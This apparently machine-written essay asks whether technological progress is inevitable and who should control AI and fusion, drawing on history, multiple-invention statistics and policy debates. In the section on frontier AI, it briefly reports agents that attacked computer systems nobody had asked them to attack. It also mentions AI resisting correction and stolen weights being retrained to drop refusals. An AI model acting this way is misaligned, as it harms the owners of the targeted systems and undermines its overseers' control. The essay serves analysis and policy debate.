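# Is technological progress inevitable, and who should control dangerous technologies such as AI and fusion?

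## The argument and the two technologies

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it. The opposing view is that people choose their technologies through research budgets, laws, markets and sometimes refusal. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, Eisikovits (2024) traces determinist claims back to the printing press and the motor car. The dispute matters most for technologies that could bring both great benefits and great dangers, because a government that believes a technology is unstoppable will spend its effort differently from one that believes it can still refuse it.

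Artificial intelligence and nuclear fusion are two such technologies. Fusion has been used in weapons since the 1950s but is not yet a commercial source of power. AI is already an everyday product. *Control and the Dark Side of Technological Progress* (Arnet, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT alone has more than 700 million weekly users.

One widely held argument about technologies of this kind runs as follows.

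1. The technology will be developed whatever anyone decides.
2. Policy should not aim at what it cannot change.
3. The harm depends on who holds the technology and what they do with it.
4. So governance should settle who funds, owns and uses it.

### What the premises need

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend one of the strongest versions of the claim that technological progress is inevitable. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. In their view, people can put barriers in its way, but physical constraints and economic incentives determine where the water ends up. Their company builds AI to automate whole jobs, and Eisikovits advises readers to notice who is calling a technology inevitable and why. That is a reason to check their evidence, but it does not refute their argument.

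The argument requires a technology to arrive at about the same date whatever anyone decides, not just to be built eventually if research continues anywhere. Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", so a government could accept their whole essay and still try to influence when a technology arrives. Their premise also does not by itself imply a policy about ownership. They conclude from it that society should hurry, because they expect full automation to bring enormous benefits.

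The principle that policy should not aim at the impossible is hard to dispute, but it rules out very little. Policy can still aim to delay what it cannot prevent, just as doctors work mostly to postpone death.

Delaying a dangerous technology can reduce the harm it does, even if it is still built. Suppose several firms are developing a desktop machine that makes almost any chemical from a recipe, including medicines and nerve agents. If nobody interferes, it will go on sale in five years, but software that detects and blocks dangerous recipes will take seven. For two years, people will have the machine without the protection. If the firms agree to wait three more years, the software will be ready a year before the machine goes on sale. However, the delay also means three more years without cheaper medicines, which could cause more deaths than the nerve agents would have.

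The gain also depends on engineers being able to write the software before they have the machine. If they need two years of testing on a finished machine, delaying the machine delays the software equally and gains nothing. The useful delay would then come between finishing the machine and selling it.

Much of the disagreement about slowing AI depends on this assumption. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has changed his mind about slowing it. His company builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In January 2026, his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would build it nearly as fast and authoritarian states would continue regardless. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted AI to improve more slowly. He wrote that slowing had made little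 sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that current models are worth studying and an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still describes a halt as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei may be wrong about how much the extra time would help, but he can consistently believe that AI is unstoppable and worth delaying.

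The premise about harm has considerable support. Arnet describes how Iran's government used face recognition, internet blackouts and AI to crush protests, with at least 7,000 deaths, whereas other people use face recognition to unlock their phones. But the premise holds generally only if the holder can direct the technology and there is some holder whom others can safely trust with it. An AI system fails the first condition, whoever owns it, if it acts against the intentions of everyone meant to direct it and they cannot correct it.

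Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, challenges the other condition. He sees the basic issue as how much power a technology confers, whether on its user or on itself. One of his examples, an obedient system serving a doomsday cult, fits the premise quite well, since the fault lies with the user. His worry about "recipes for ruin" is more damaging. These are cheap, simple procedures by which a small group with ordinary education and resources could do catastrophic harm. If such a recipe becomes common knowledge, no one can choose who holds it any more.

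Finally, the conclusion requires that someone be able to hold the technology, keep others from it and remain answerable for its use. According to Arnet, people are protected from undue power when the power does not exist, when other institutions restrain it, or when its holder chooses not to use it. Relying on the holder's choice leaves everyone else at the holder's mercy, and preventing the power from existing raises the question of whether a capability should exist, which the argument had set aside. Choosing who holds a technology can also change how fast it develops. Amodei admits that a safety-minded company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, and that by leading it accelerates the field.

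### Three policies

Control is the power to decide whether a technology is funded, built, released or used, and for what purpose. Anyone who thinks the argument is incomplete can consider two other policies alongside it. Slowing reduces the overall pace at which a technology's capabilities grow. Shaping speeds up, holds back or redirects particular capabilities while the field as a whole continues.

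A government that cared mainly about control would license the chemical machine to hospitals and drug companies, inspect them, and make private ownership a crime. This works as long as the machine is hard to steal and amateurs cannot build one. Under a policy of slowing, all the firms would hold back for three years. This works only if every capable firm takes part and somebody writes the screening software in the meantime.

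A shaping policy would not change the launch date. The government would pay for the software and for nerve-agent detectors now, and the firms would leave out the reaction steps that only nerve agents require. If medicines require the same steps, there is little the firms can leave out. The mathematician John von Neumann thought such overlap was usual. Nielsen quotes his 1955 remark that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate the lions from the lambs. Nielsen still thinks that the order in which technologies arrive matters. An effective missile shield has different effects depending on whether it comes before or after many states have long-range missiles.

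In practice, plans combine these policies. In his January essay, Amodei proposed denying advanced chips to autocracies, which is a decision about who controls AI, and using the resulting lead to build more carefully, which is a modest form of slowing.

### Fusion as a bomb and as a power source

An atomic nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, which are bound most tightly in nuclei around the size of iron. A reaction that turns loosely bound nuclei into more tightly bound ones releases energy. As EUROfusion's *Fusion vs Fission* explains, fission does this by splitting very heavy nuclei such as uranium, and fusion does it by joining very light ones such as hydrogen.

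Today's nuclear power stations all use fission. A uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, breaks up and throws out more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Operators have to keep this chain reaction in check. Fusion involves no such chain, and the difficulty is to get it going at all, because nuclei carry positive charge and repel one another. Only at enormous speeds do they come close enough to join. Most reactor designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen:

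deuterium + tritium → helium + neutron + 17.6 MeV

A million electronvolts (MeV) is a tiny amount of energy by everyday standards, but burning coal yields only a few electronvolts per atom. Sauter (2026), in *Fusion Energy in Nuclear Weapons Law*, calculates that a bottle of water and less than a gram of lithium hold about as much fusion energy as three tonnes of coal release when burned. Lithium is needed because tritium is scarce in nature. A power plant would surround its fuel with a layer called a blanket, where escaping neutrons would deposit their heat and turn lithium into fresh tritium.

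The fuel must reach more than 100 million degrees Celsius, according to *What is Nuclear Fusion?*, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work. That is hotter than the core of the Sun, where immense gravity presses the nuclei together and lets them fuse at a lower temperature. Fuel this hot is a plasma, an electrically charged gas. The most common design, the tokamak, uses magnets to hold the plasma in a ring-shaped chamber. Other designs use lasers to compress small pellets of fuel.

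A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to heat and compress its fusion fuel, which ignites in an instant. A magnetic fusion reactor never contains enough fuel for such an explosion. It takes in a little at a time, and any disturbance cools the plasma and stops the reaction within seconds. For these reasons, the IAEA's question-and-answer page *Fusion* says that fusion reactors cannot produce weapons.

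That answer is right about explosions but incomplete about weapons materials. An operator who secretly put uranium-238 or thorium-232 in the blanket could use the neutrons to make plutonium or uranium-233, both of which can fuel a fission bomb. *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors* (2025) estimates that a gigawatt-scale plant could produce tens of kilograms a week. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors would have one large advantage, since a legitimate fusion plant has no reason to keep uranium or thorium on site, and Clean Energy Wire considers such misuse relatively easy to monitor. Still, who holds the technology matters even without a chain reaction. *Lithium enrichment threatens to curb fusion deployment* (2026), which examines how the enriched lithium in the blanket is relevant to weapons, concludes that fusion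 "still requires responsible end users", unlike other renewable sources.

No fusion plant yet sells electricity. Gibney (2026) reports in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* that physicists at the US National Ignition Facility have produced a reaction that briefly gave out more energy than it took in. That comparison leaves out most of the electricity the lasers drew. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a leading private developer in Massachusetts, had built three-quarters of its demonstration tokamak by April 2026 and plans a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia for the early 2030s. The company has published calculations in which the plant produces more electricity than it consumes, but some researchers told Gibney that they want to see results from a working reactor first. The IAEA reports a more cautious consensus that an electricity-producing plant could be running by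 2050.

The company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, acknowledged in CNN's *This company says nuclear fusion could finally power the grid and soon* that success is not certain, but added that important technologies "go from impossible to inevitable very quickly". The claim that fusion power is inevitable is therefore still a forecast about unfinished engineering, made in part by people who are raising money to finish it.

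### Frontier AI, compute and weights

A frontier AI model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer has the formula predict each successive word fragment in a text, then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of fragments, the model can write, translate and program. Developers then train it further on tasks and on human judgements of its answers. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand, which is one reason developers have trouble predicting what a model will do.

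Training an AI model takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips. For models that use every weight in every prediction, engineers' rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion fragments, would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would take nearly five centuries to complete them, while ten thousand such chips would take about seventeen days.

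Using the finished model takes far less computation than training it. Each fragment the model writes takes roughly 2 × N operations, so the training run takes as much computation as writing 30 trillion fragments. At two bytes each, the weights fill a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive.

Anyone who obtains that file gets the product of the training run without paying for it. Some developers publish their weights deliberately. Others keep them on their servers and sell access, which lets them watch for misuse and cut off customers. A thief who takes the file avoids these controls and can retrain the model to drop the refusals its developer built in. A rival can also copy some of the model's abilities without the file by training a new model on its answers, a method called distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei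 wants stronger measures against theft and unauthorised distillation, as well as restrictions on chips for China.

The restrictions on chips follow from the same facts. A government can shut down or inspect a fusion plant, but it cannot recall a model's weights once others have copied them. Chips are physical and hard to make, and training a frontier model or running many copies of one requires a great number of them. Control over AI therefore depends largely on guarding the weights before they leak and on knowing where the chips are.

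Even perfect custody would not fix the other weakness in the premise about harm, because AI systems can do harm while their developer has custody of them. Amodei bases part of his case for slowing AI development on a 2026 incident involving a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI held the weights and the chips throughout, but the agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

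The table compares fusion as a power source with frontier AI; the hydrogen bomb is a separate device with a separate history.

| | Fusion power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| State of development | Experiments and demonstration machines; no plant sells electricity | On sale and in wide use, with capabilities still rising |
| Cost of entry | Very high: every plant is a large construction project with unproven engineering | Very high for training a frontier model, far lower for running a copy |
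| Ease of copying | Low: designs travel easily, but each owner must build a plant | High for weights once they leak; low for advanced chips |
| Form of danger | Diversion of neutrons or materials to weapons; no runaway reaction | Misuse, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons; loss of control; concentrated power |
| Main funders | Governments, with growing private investment | Mostly private companies and their investors |

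## What "inevitable" can mean

Someone who calls a technology inevitable may mean any of four things:

- *Inevitable in the end*: somebody will build the technology at some time, if research continues anywhere.
- *Inevitable on schedule*: the technology will arrive at about the same date whatever anyone decides.
- *Inevitable for one actor*: if one state or firm abstains, another will build the technology, though all of them together could still stop it.
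- *Inevitable for all together*: even a joint decision by the leading states and firms could not prevent it.

A technology can be inevitable without its timing being fixed. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculating machine in the 1820s, and Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, notes that engineers had built most of it by 1991. By then, electronic computers had been doing the same work for decades. Sandberg adds that workshops in Babbage's day could probably have made the machine accurately enough, so it might have arrived more than a century sooner if someone had finished the work.

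Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, quotes the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, who thought that if neither Alexander Graham Bell nor Elisha Gray had invented the telephone in 1876, someone else would have done so within a year or two. But Kroeber was asking only whether it mattered who the inventor was. No government tried to stop the telephone, so nobody knows whether a ban would have delayed it.

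In 1995, blinding lasers looked inevitable from the standpoint of any country acting alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross believed that their production and spread were imminent, so a country that gave them up alone could have expected others to go ahead. That October, states agreed on a joint ban before anyone had used the lasers in battle. This was a fairly easy case, since Sandberg reports that interest in such weapons appears low, and weapons that dazzle people may partly get round the ban.

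Recreational drugs come closest to being inevitable even when countries act together. Governments have spent decades trying to reduce supply and demand, yet production and use remain widespread, and chemists keep inventing new drugs that fall outside the law. However, prohibition drastically reduced research into what the drugs do, and work on psychedelics is only now recovering. A joint ban can therefore delay research by decades even if it fails to stop production and use.

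The argument's first premise requires the technology to arrive on schedule no matter what people decide, individually or jointly. Suppose one of the firms developing the chemical machine drops out, and a rival still launches it in the same month. That would be a good reason for a single firm not to bother quitting, but not for all the firms to give up on an agreement.

People often offer evidence for one kind of inevitability as if it supported another. Winner recounts a 1945 conversation among captured German physicists after they learned of the bombing of Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg argued that Otto Hahn, who had discovered uranium fission, bore no special responsibility, because Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have discovered it a few years later. He called the whole development unavoidable. But if he was right that it might have taken others a few more years, Hahn was replaceable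 but the date was not fixed. Hahn made his discovery in December 1938, so with a few years' delay, the war could easily have ended before anyone had a bomb.

### The completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known claim that technologies are inevitable in the end. In his technological completion conjecture, which Sandberg quotes in a 2009 version, he proposes that people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively stop.

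The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than devices, so it could be true even if nobody had ever built Babbage's machine. It also applies only if research continues, so it would imply nothing about what people would build after a catastrophe or a world government ended research.

The conjecture also doesn't imply anything about dates. It is true if every important capability eventually arrives, whether in 2030 or 3030, provided that research goes on. It also leaves open which of two capabilities comes first. Sandberg, for example, sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and he thinks the opposite order would have spared the New World its massive pandemics.

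This makes the conjecture hard to refute. If nobody has built something after 500 years of research, defenders of the conjecture can reply that somebody will build it later. A government deciding what to do in the next ten years can learn very little from such a prediction.

One of several objections Sandberg considers is that resources are finite, while the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components. With ten kinds of part and eighty places to put them, there are 10⁸⁰ possible designs, roughly as many as atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will build them all. Sandberg finds this objection uninteresting because what matters is whether an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability it needed or wanted.

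I think that is a fair answer, but it weakens the conjecture, because it means people *will* obtain a capability only if someone wants it enough. Sandberg himself attributes the apparent success of the bans on human reproductive cloning to very low demand.

Another objection is that technology is path-dependent, meaning early choices make some later developments easier and others harder. Sandberg accepts this for limited periods but reads the conjecture as ruling it out over the whole of history. Most studies of path dependence cover periods too short to settle whether it lasts that long.

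The most practical objection is that people might prevent a dangerous technology by acting together. Sandberg thinks the possibility of world-ending technologies is a good reason to try, but he is not optimistic. None of the bans he reviews was completely effective, and he expects that somebody will sooner or later develop deadly technologies that are cheap and easy to hide, because any large population contains a few people who will ignore a ban. His pessimism applies less directly to fusion plants and the training of frontier AI models, which are currently expensive and hard to hide.

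### Technological determinism and its critics

Bostrom's conjecture does not explain why technology advances or how it affects society. Determinists have theories about both.

Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued that technology develops in a roughly fixed order. A society has to master the hand-mill before the steam-mill, and electricity before nuclear power. As evidence, he pointed to independent inventors who reach the same result at about the same time, and to the rarity of sudden leaps. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. He also cited scientists' willingness to predict general capabilities decades ahead.

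Heilbroner also offered an explanation. Inventors depend on what people already know and on industry's ability to make the parts. James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great difficulty fitting the piston of their steam engine to its cylinder because precise metalworking was still at an early stage. Heilbroner thought these constraints made a fixed order plausible but did not prove one.

A fixed order of inventions does not determine when each will appear, and Heilbroner denied that anyone could draw up a timetable. Hero of Alexandria made a small steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy, and well over a thousand years passed before steam powered industry.

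Heilbroner's fixed order and Sandberg's often accidental one mostly describe different cases. Steam engines need accurate metalwork, so they have to come after it. Vaccines and ocean-going ships do not need each other, so either could have come first. They do disagree about Babbage's calculator. Heilbroner called it a machine born too soon, whereas Sandberg thinks the workshops of the time could probably have built it, which would mean that something other than workmanship held it back.

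Heilbroner thought that what people want influences how technology develops. Manufacturers in France and then in England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method spread in neither country because there was little government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He also favoured what the philosopher William James had called "soft determinism" about the effects of machines. He was confident that a society with computers would need technicians and bureaucrats, but not about whether it would be capitalist or communist.

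He concluded that determinism is a problem of a particular period, in which technical change has accelerated but the institutions that might guide it are still rudimentary. On this view, a technology that was practically unstoppable in 1967 could be stopped later if people build those institutions.

Winner, a political theorist, distinguishes the claim that technology develops by itself from the claim that it determines how people live. He divides the strong form of the second claim into two hypotheses. One is that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its social patterns, and the other is that technological change is the most important source of social change. Neither implies that anyone had to build the technology. For example, cars remade cities, but that does not show that cars were inevitable. Someone could consistently believe that AI will transform society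 and that governments could still stop its development.

Winner suggests that "technological drift" may be a better name than determinism for some technological change, but he does not conclude that people are in charge of it. One of his examples comes from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland who adopted snowmobiles in the 1960s. The machines made the annual round-up much faster, but the herds shrank, possibly because the chase strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines, and some had to sell their animals and give up herding. Within a few years a highly egalitarian community had become unequal, although nobody had chosen that.

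The case also fits poorly with the premise that harm depends on who holds a technology and what they do with it. The herders used their own snowmobiles for herding, as they had intended. The damage came from the combined effect of many reasonable decisions.

Critics of determinism reply that people shape technology at every stage. Winner, in *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, describes one version of this view, the "social determination of technology", in which the social or economic system around a technology matters and the technology itself does not. The argument for settling who holds a technology draws on both determinism and its critics, since its first premise is determinist about invention and its premise about harm is close to social determination. Both premises can be true, but evidence for one does not support the other.

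By 1998, Winner was firmly on the side of the critics, writing in MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* that historians and sociologists of technology found ideas of inevitability laughable. His example was the household refrigerator, which runs on electricity rather than gas because the electric power industry influenced what consumers chose. *Taking apart the roads ahead* similarly argues that users' resistance helps explain why so many predicted futures of information technology never fully arrived.

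These examples show that people had a choice about a technology's design and how far it spread. They do not show that people could have prevented the underlying capability, because a gas refrigerator also keeps food cold. The refrigerator is therefore weak evidence against the completion conjecture, but much better evidence against the claim that we must accept a technology in the form its makers prefer.

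Building a technology and using it are also separate decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites Roland's comparison of military technology to an open door. People first decide whether to open the door by inventing something, then whether to walk through it by using it.

### Inevitability in political argument

Two recent studies examine how people use claims of this kind in debates about AI.

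Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation and sorted short passages of testimony into recurring themes. The technology industry and senators widely shared three assumptions: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must develop it in line with American values.

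The evidence for a shared belief in inevitability comes mostly from quotations. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach finds the assumption implicit in the testimony of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who presented a choice between releasing AI gradually and building a very powerful system in secret, without mentioning the option of not building it.

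Leach makes a good case that the idea was common at the hearings, but a weaker one that senators got it from industry. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked up the metaphor from Dally's testimony. Not everyone accepted the assumption, either. Two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Leach did the coding alone and did not test whether AI is inevitable or whether the claim changed any senator's vote.

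Leach also identifies an apparent contradiction in what industry witnesses said. They described AI as unstoppable but warned that heavy regulation would hold back innovation. If rules can slow AI, then at least its timing is not inevitable. The witnesses could answer that American rules would slow only American companies while foreign ones carried on. But that would mean only that no country could stop AI alone, and an international agreement might still do so.

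*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-style texts. One is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Another is by Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who wants faster progress and less regulation. The third is from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is concerned with the harm AI does to marginalised communities. The paper compares the future described in each text, the predicted winners and losers, the role of science, and how much people can still change what happens.

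They conclude that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR each treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy each proposes. MIRI expects catastrophe unless there is an international "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen expects abundance as long as governments leave markets alone. DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequalities unless communities organise against it.

I don't think this amounts to determinism in the sense the argument requires. An engineer who says a dam will burst unless someone repairs it is not a fatalist. MIRI's proposal makes sense only if AI is not inevitable when everyone acts together, and DAIR explicitly defends refusing to build harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev do show that people with opposite politics all describe the present as a turning point with one acceptable way out, which tends to hide other options.

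Their study covers three texts that they chose for their prominence, and they call it a snapshot. They see similar assumptions in several governments' AI policies but say they cannot explain how such ideas reach policymakers. They also cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, so the idea is not confined to companies with products to sell.

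### Can the claim make itself true?

In his 1998 column, Winner made a more serious charge than self-interest. He argued that if everyone thinks a technological trend is inescapable, it probably will become so, because the people who should be making decisions won't bother.

Jedlička applies the same idea to AI and explains it with the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run. A bank may be sound, but if its customers believe it is about to fail, they will rush to withdraw their money and the bank will fail.

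Restraint can fail in a similar way. Suppose a pause in AI development works only if all five leading developers join. Each loses 1 unit by joining, whether or not the pause holds, and a successful pause is worth 4 units to each. A developer will then join if it thinks the chance of success is above 25%. Suppose the real chance is 40% if they all try, but confident speeches persuade them that it is only 10%. The pause never happens because nobody joins, and the speakers appear to have been right.

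This can happen only when restraint was possible to begin with. If a technology would arrive even if everyone tried together to stop it, discouraging people from trying doesn't affect whether it arrives. Belief also cannot overcome physical obstacles. Confidence that fusion power is coming may attract investors, and their money may bring it sooner, but confidence cannot make a reactor work if its design fails to keep the plasma hot.

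Claiming that a technology is inevitable can also lead people to resist it. Jedlička expects the prospect of powerful AI to provoke opposition as well as acceptance, and criticises forecasts that leave this out. Someone who hears that AI will inevitably take their job may campaign for a ban rather than retrain.

There is little evidence on which effect is larger. Winner asserts the self-fulfilling effect without testing it, and Jedlička's paper is conceptual. Blumenthal's dismissal of a pause is at least an example of a legislator setting an option aside because he did not expect it to happen. But he compared the situation to a gold rush with hardly anyone enforcing the law, so he may have been describing the politics of the time accurately. A proper test would compare similar legislators who had and had not heard the claim to see which worked on proposals for restraint.

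Dally's company sells the chips that AI developers use, and it would lose business if governments limited training. But he was right that AI algorithms are widely published and that anyone can send software around the world in an instant. These facts show that governments can't control existing software, but not that they can't control the chips developers need to train a more capable model.

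## Simultaneous invention as evidence for inevitability

Different people have often invented the same thing independently at about the same time. This suggests that these inventions would have appeared even without any particular inventor. Barnett and colleagues gave the strongest recent version of this argument in October 2025.

### The dependency tree

They describe technology as a tree of dependencies that people discover rather than design. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or an electric light before learning to generate electricity. This is close to Heilbroner's claim that inventions come in a fixed order. They add that technologies tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once, and that societies with no contact with each other develop the same basic technologies.

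The argument includes three main cases of simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found a way to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing an electric current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain that April. The third case is the telephone, which Kroeber also used as an example. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's patent application was the fifth filing of the day, and Elisha Gray's caveat, a notice that he was working on an almost identical design, was the thirty-ninth.

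Barnett and colleagues also apply the argument to AI. They infer from NVIDIA's revenue that enough compute to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The gap was short, but the compute existed by 2020 only because customers had bought so many chips. Drago adds in *Technocalvinism* that several choices sped up AI before it was profitable. Donors put a billion dollars into OpenAI without expecting a return, and Google published the design behind today's language models instead of keeping it secret.

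The rest of the essay argues that societies give up a technology only when it has a good substitute, and that AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that assists them.

The essay ends by inviting software engineers to join the authors' company, Mechanize, and "help accelerate the inevitable", which shows their commercial interest. Drago, who co-founded a company called Workshop Labs and wants engineers to build AI that assists people instead, thinks the invitation undermines their claim, because nobody needs to recruit for something that is bound to happen. This is a bit unfair, since people can sensibly try to speed up something they consider certain. But if extra engineers can make automation arrive sooner, then when it arrives depends on people's decisions.

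### Lists of multiple inventions

The classic evidence comes from *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922), which lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Once railways and electric motors exist, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly, 2010).

"Are Inventions Inevitable?" (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) takes most of its cases from published histories of science and engineering. Some are striking, such as the discovery of sunspots by four astronomers in 1611 and of oxygen by both Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley in 1774. Others are much weaker. The list credits the principle of hydrostatics to Archimedes, who died in 212 BC, and to Simon Stevin in 1608. At best, a gap of eighteen centuries suggests that somebody would eventually have found the principle without Archimedes, but it is no evidence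 that the discovery had to come when it did.

Anyone making such a list also has to decide whether the inventors worked independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how Goodyear had made it.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing in 1961 from about 260 cases that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that single discoveries are the exceptions that need explaining. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes his view that discoveries are "in principle, potential multiples". The historian Brooke explains that Merton pointed to scientists' anxiety about being first. If scientists expect rivals to overtake them, a discovery made once may be one where the first announcement stopped rivals from finishing.

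This probably happens quite often, since few people continue working on a problem after reading the solution. But it makes Merton's claim very hard to refute, because discoveries made by two people support it, and a discovery made by one person can be counted as one that others would have made if the solution hadn't been published first. Merton himself called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

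In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton also wrote that a discovery becomes inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and once a good number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Governments and companies strongly influence how many people work on a problem by what they fund, reward and forbid. So by the time a discovery is inevitable in Merton's sense, people have already made many of the decisions that the first premise treats as irrelevant.

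### How common multiples are

A list of simultaneous discoveries cannot show how common they are, because it omits everything that only one person discovered. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure the rate.

In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, most said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was around 2.5%. A later study of structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein structure they solve, found independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided only 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, or roughly one for every 5,000 patents.

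Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If there is a 3% chance each year that somebody else publishes it, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. At that rate, the typical idea might easily go unpublished for decades.

Important ideas attract more people, though. If the chance that someone publishes an idea rises to 10% a year, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that someone else would probably make the major discoveries, but might not make the minor ones. The discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance nobody sees in advance.

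For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, looked for parallel work on about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases, somebody else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. In 72 cases, or 38%, somebody else had succeeded or nearly succeeded. That is much higher than the rates for ordinary papers and patents, but well below the rate in Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, which reports from earlier surveys that independent teams invented almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time.

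Potter also investigated how long inventions take to appear once they are possible, in a post excerpted by the blog (Roughly) Daily. He had the AI model Claude estimate when people could first have made each of 166 major inventions. Claude estimated that more than half appeared within ten years of becoming straightforward to make. By its estimates, thirty came over a century after they first became plausible, but 29 of those date from before 1900.

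These estimates are the best support for the claim that technologies now appear soon after they become possible, but they are an AI model's guesses, as Potter stresses. His list also includes only inventions that somebody eventually made, so it leaves out any that people could have made in 1900 but still haven't.

### The chance model

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed how simultaneous discoveries could be common even if people missed many discoveries. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men reaching into a tree with a thousand apples, each grabbing one at random. Some apples end up in several hands, while others stay on the tree.

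The number of hands on an apple approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often an event happens when there are many opportunities and each has a small chance of success. If the average number of discoverers per possible discovery is *m*, the probability that a discovery has exactly *k* discoverers is:

P(k) = mᵏ e⁻ᵐ / k!

With a thousand men and a thousand apples, *m* is 1, so the probability of no discoverer is e⁻¹, or about 37%, and the probability of exactly one is the same.

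| Independent discoverers | Out of 1,000 possible discoveries |
|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
| Two | 184 |
| Three or more | 80 |

So people make 632 of the thousand possible discoveries and miss the other 368, more than a third. Of the 632, 264 (42%) are multiples, and a historian who saw only the 632 might conclude that discoveries were practically bound to happen.

Nobody can count the missed discoveries, so researchers have to infer *m* from the multiples. In a Poisson distribution, the number of triples divided by the number of doubles equals *m*/3. A list with one triple for every three doubles therefore implies that *m* is 1. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton fitted the distribution to such lists and eventually collected 1,434 multiples.

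Potter's figures allow a rough version of the same calculation. If 38% of the inventions people made were multiples, *m* is about 0.9, and people missed around 41% of the possible inventions. His broader count, which includes descriptions and failed attempts, gives an *m* of about 1.4, which means people missed 24% of the possible inventions.

"Missed" here means missed so far. If research continues and the average rises to 3, the missed share falls to 5%. The model is therefore compatible with Bostrom's conjecture that people eventually obtain every important capability, but it gives much less support to the idea that each one arrives at a set time.

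The model also rests on the weak assumptions that all discoveries are equally attractive and equally difficult, and that researchers choose problems independently. Researchers read each other's work, crowd into promising fields and usually drop a problem once somebody has solved it.

In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found that a Poisson distribution does not fit any of four datasets: Merton's cases, Simonton's cases, a protein database and a new set of multiples they drew from 12,564 influential papers. In each, a few discoveries had far more discoverers than the distribution predicts.

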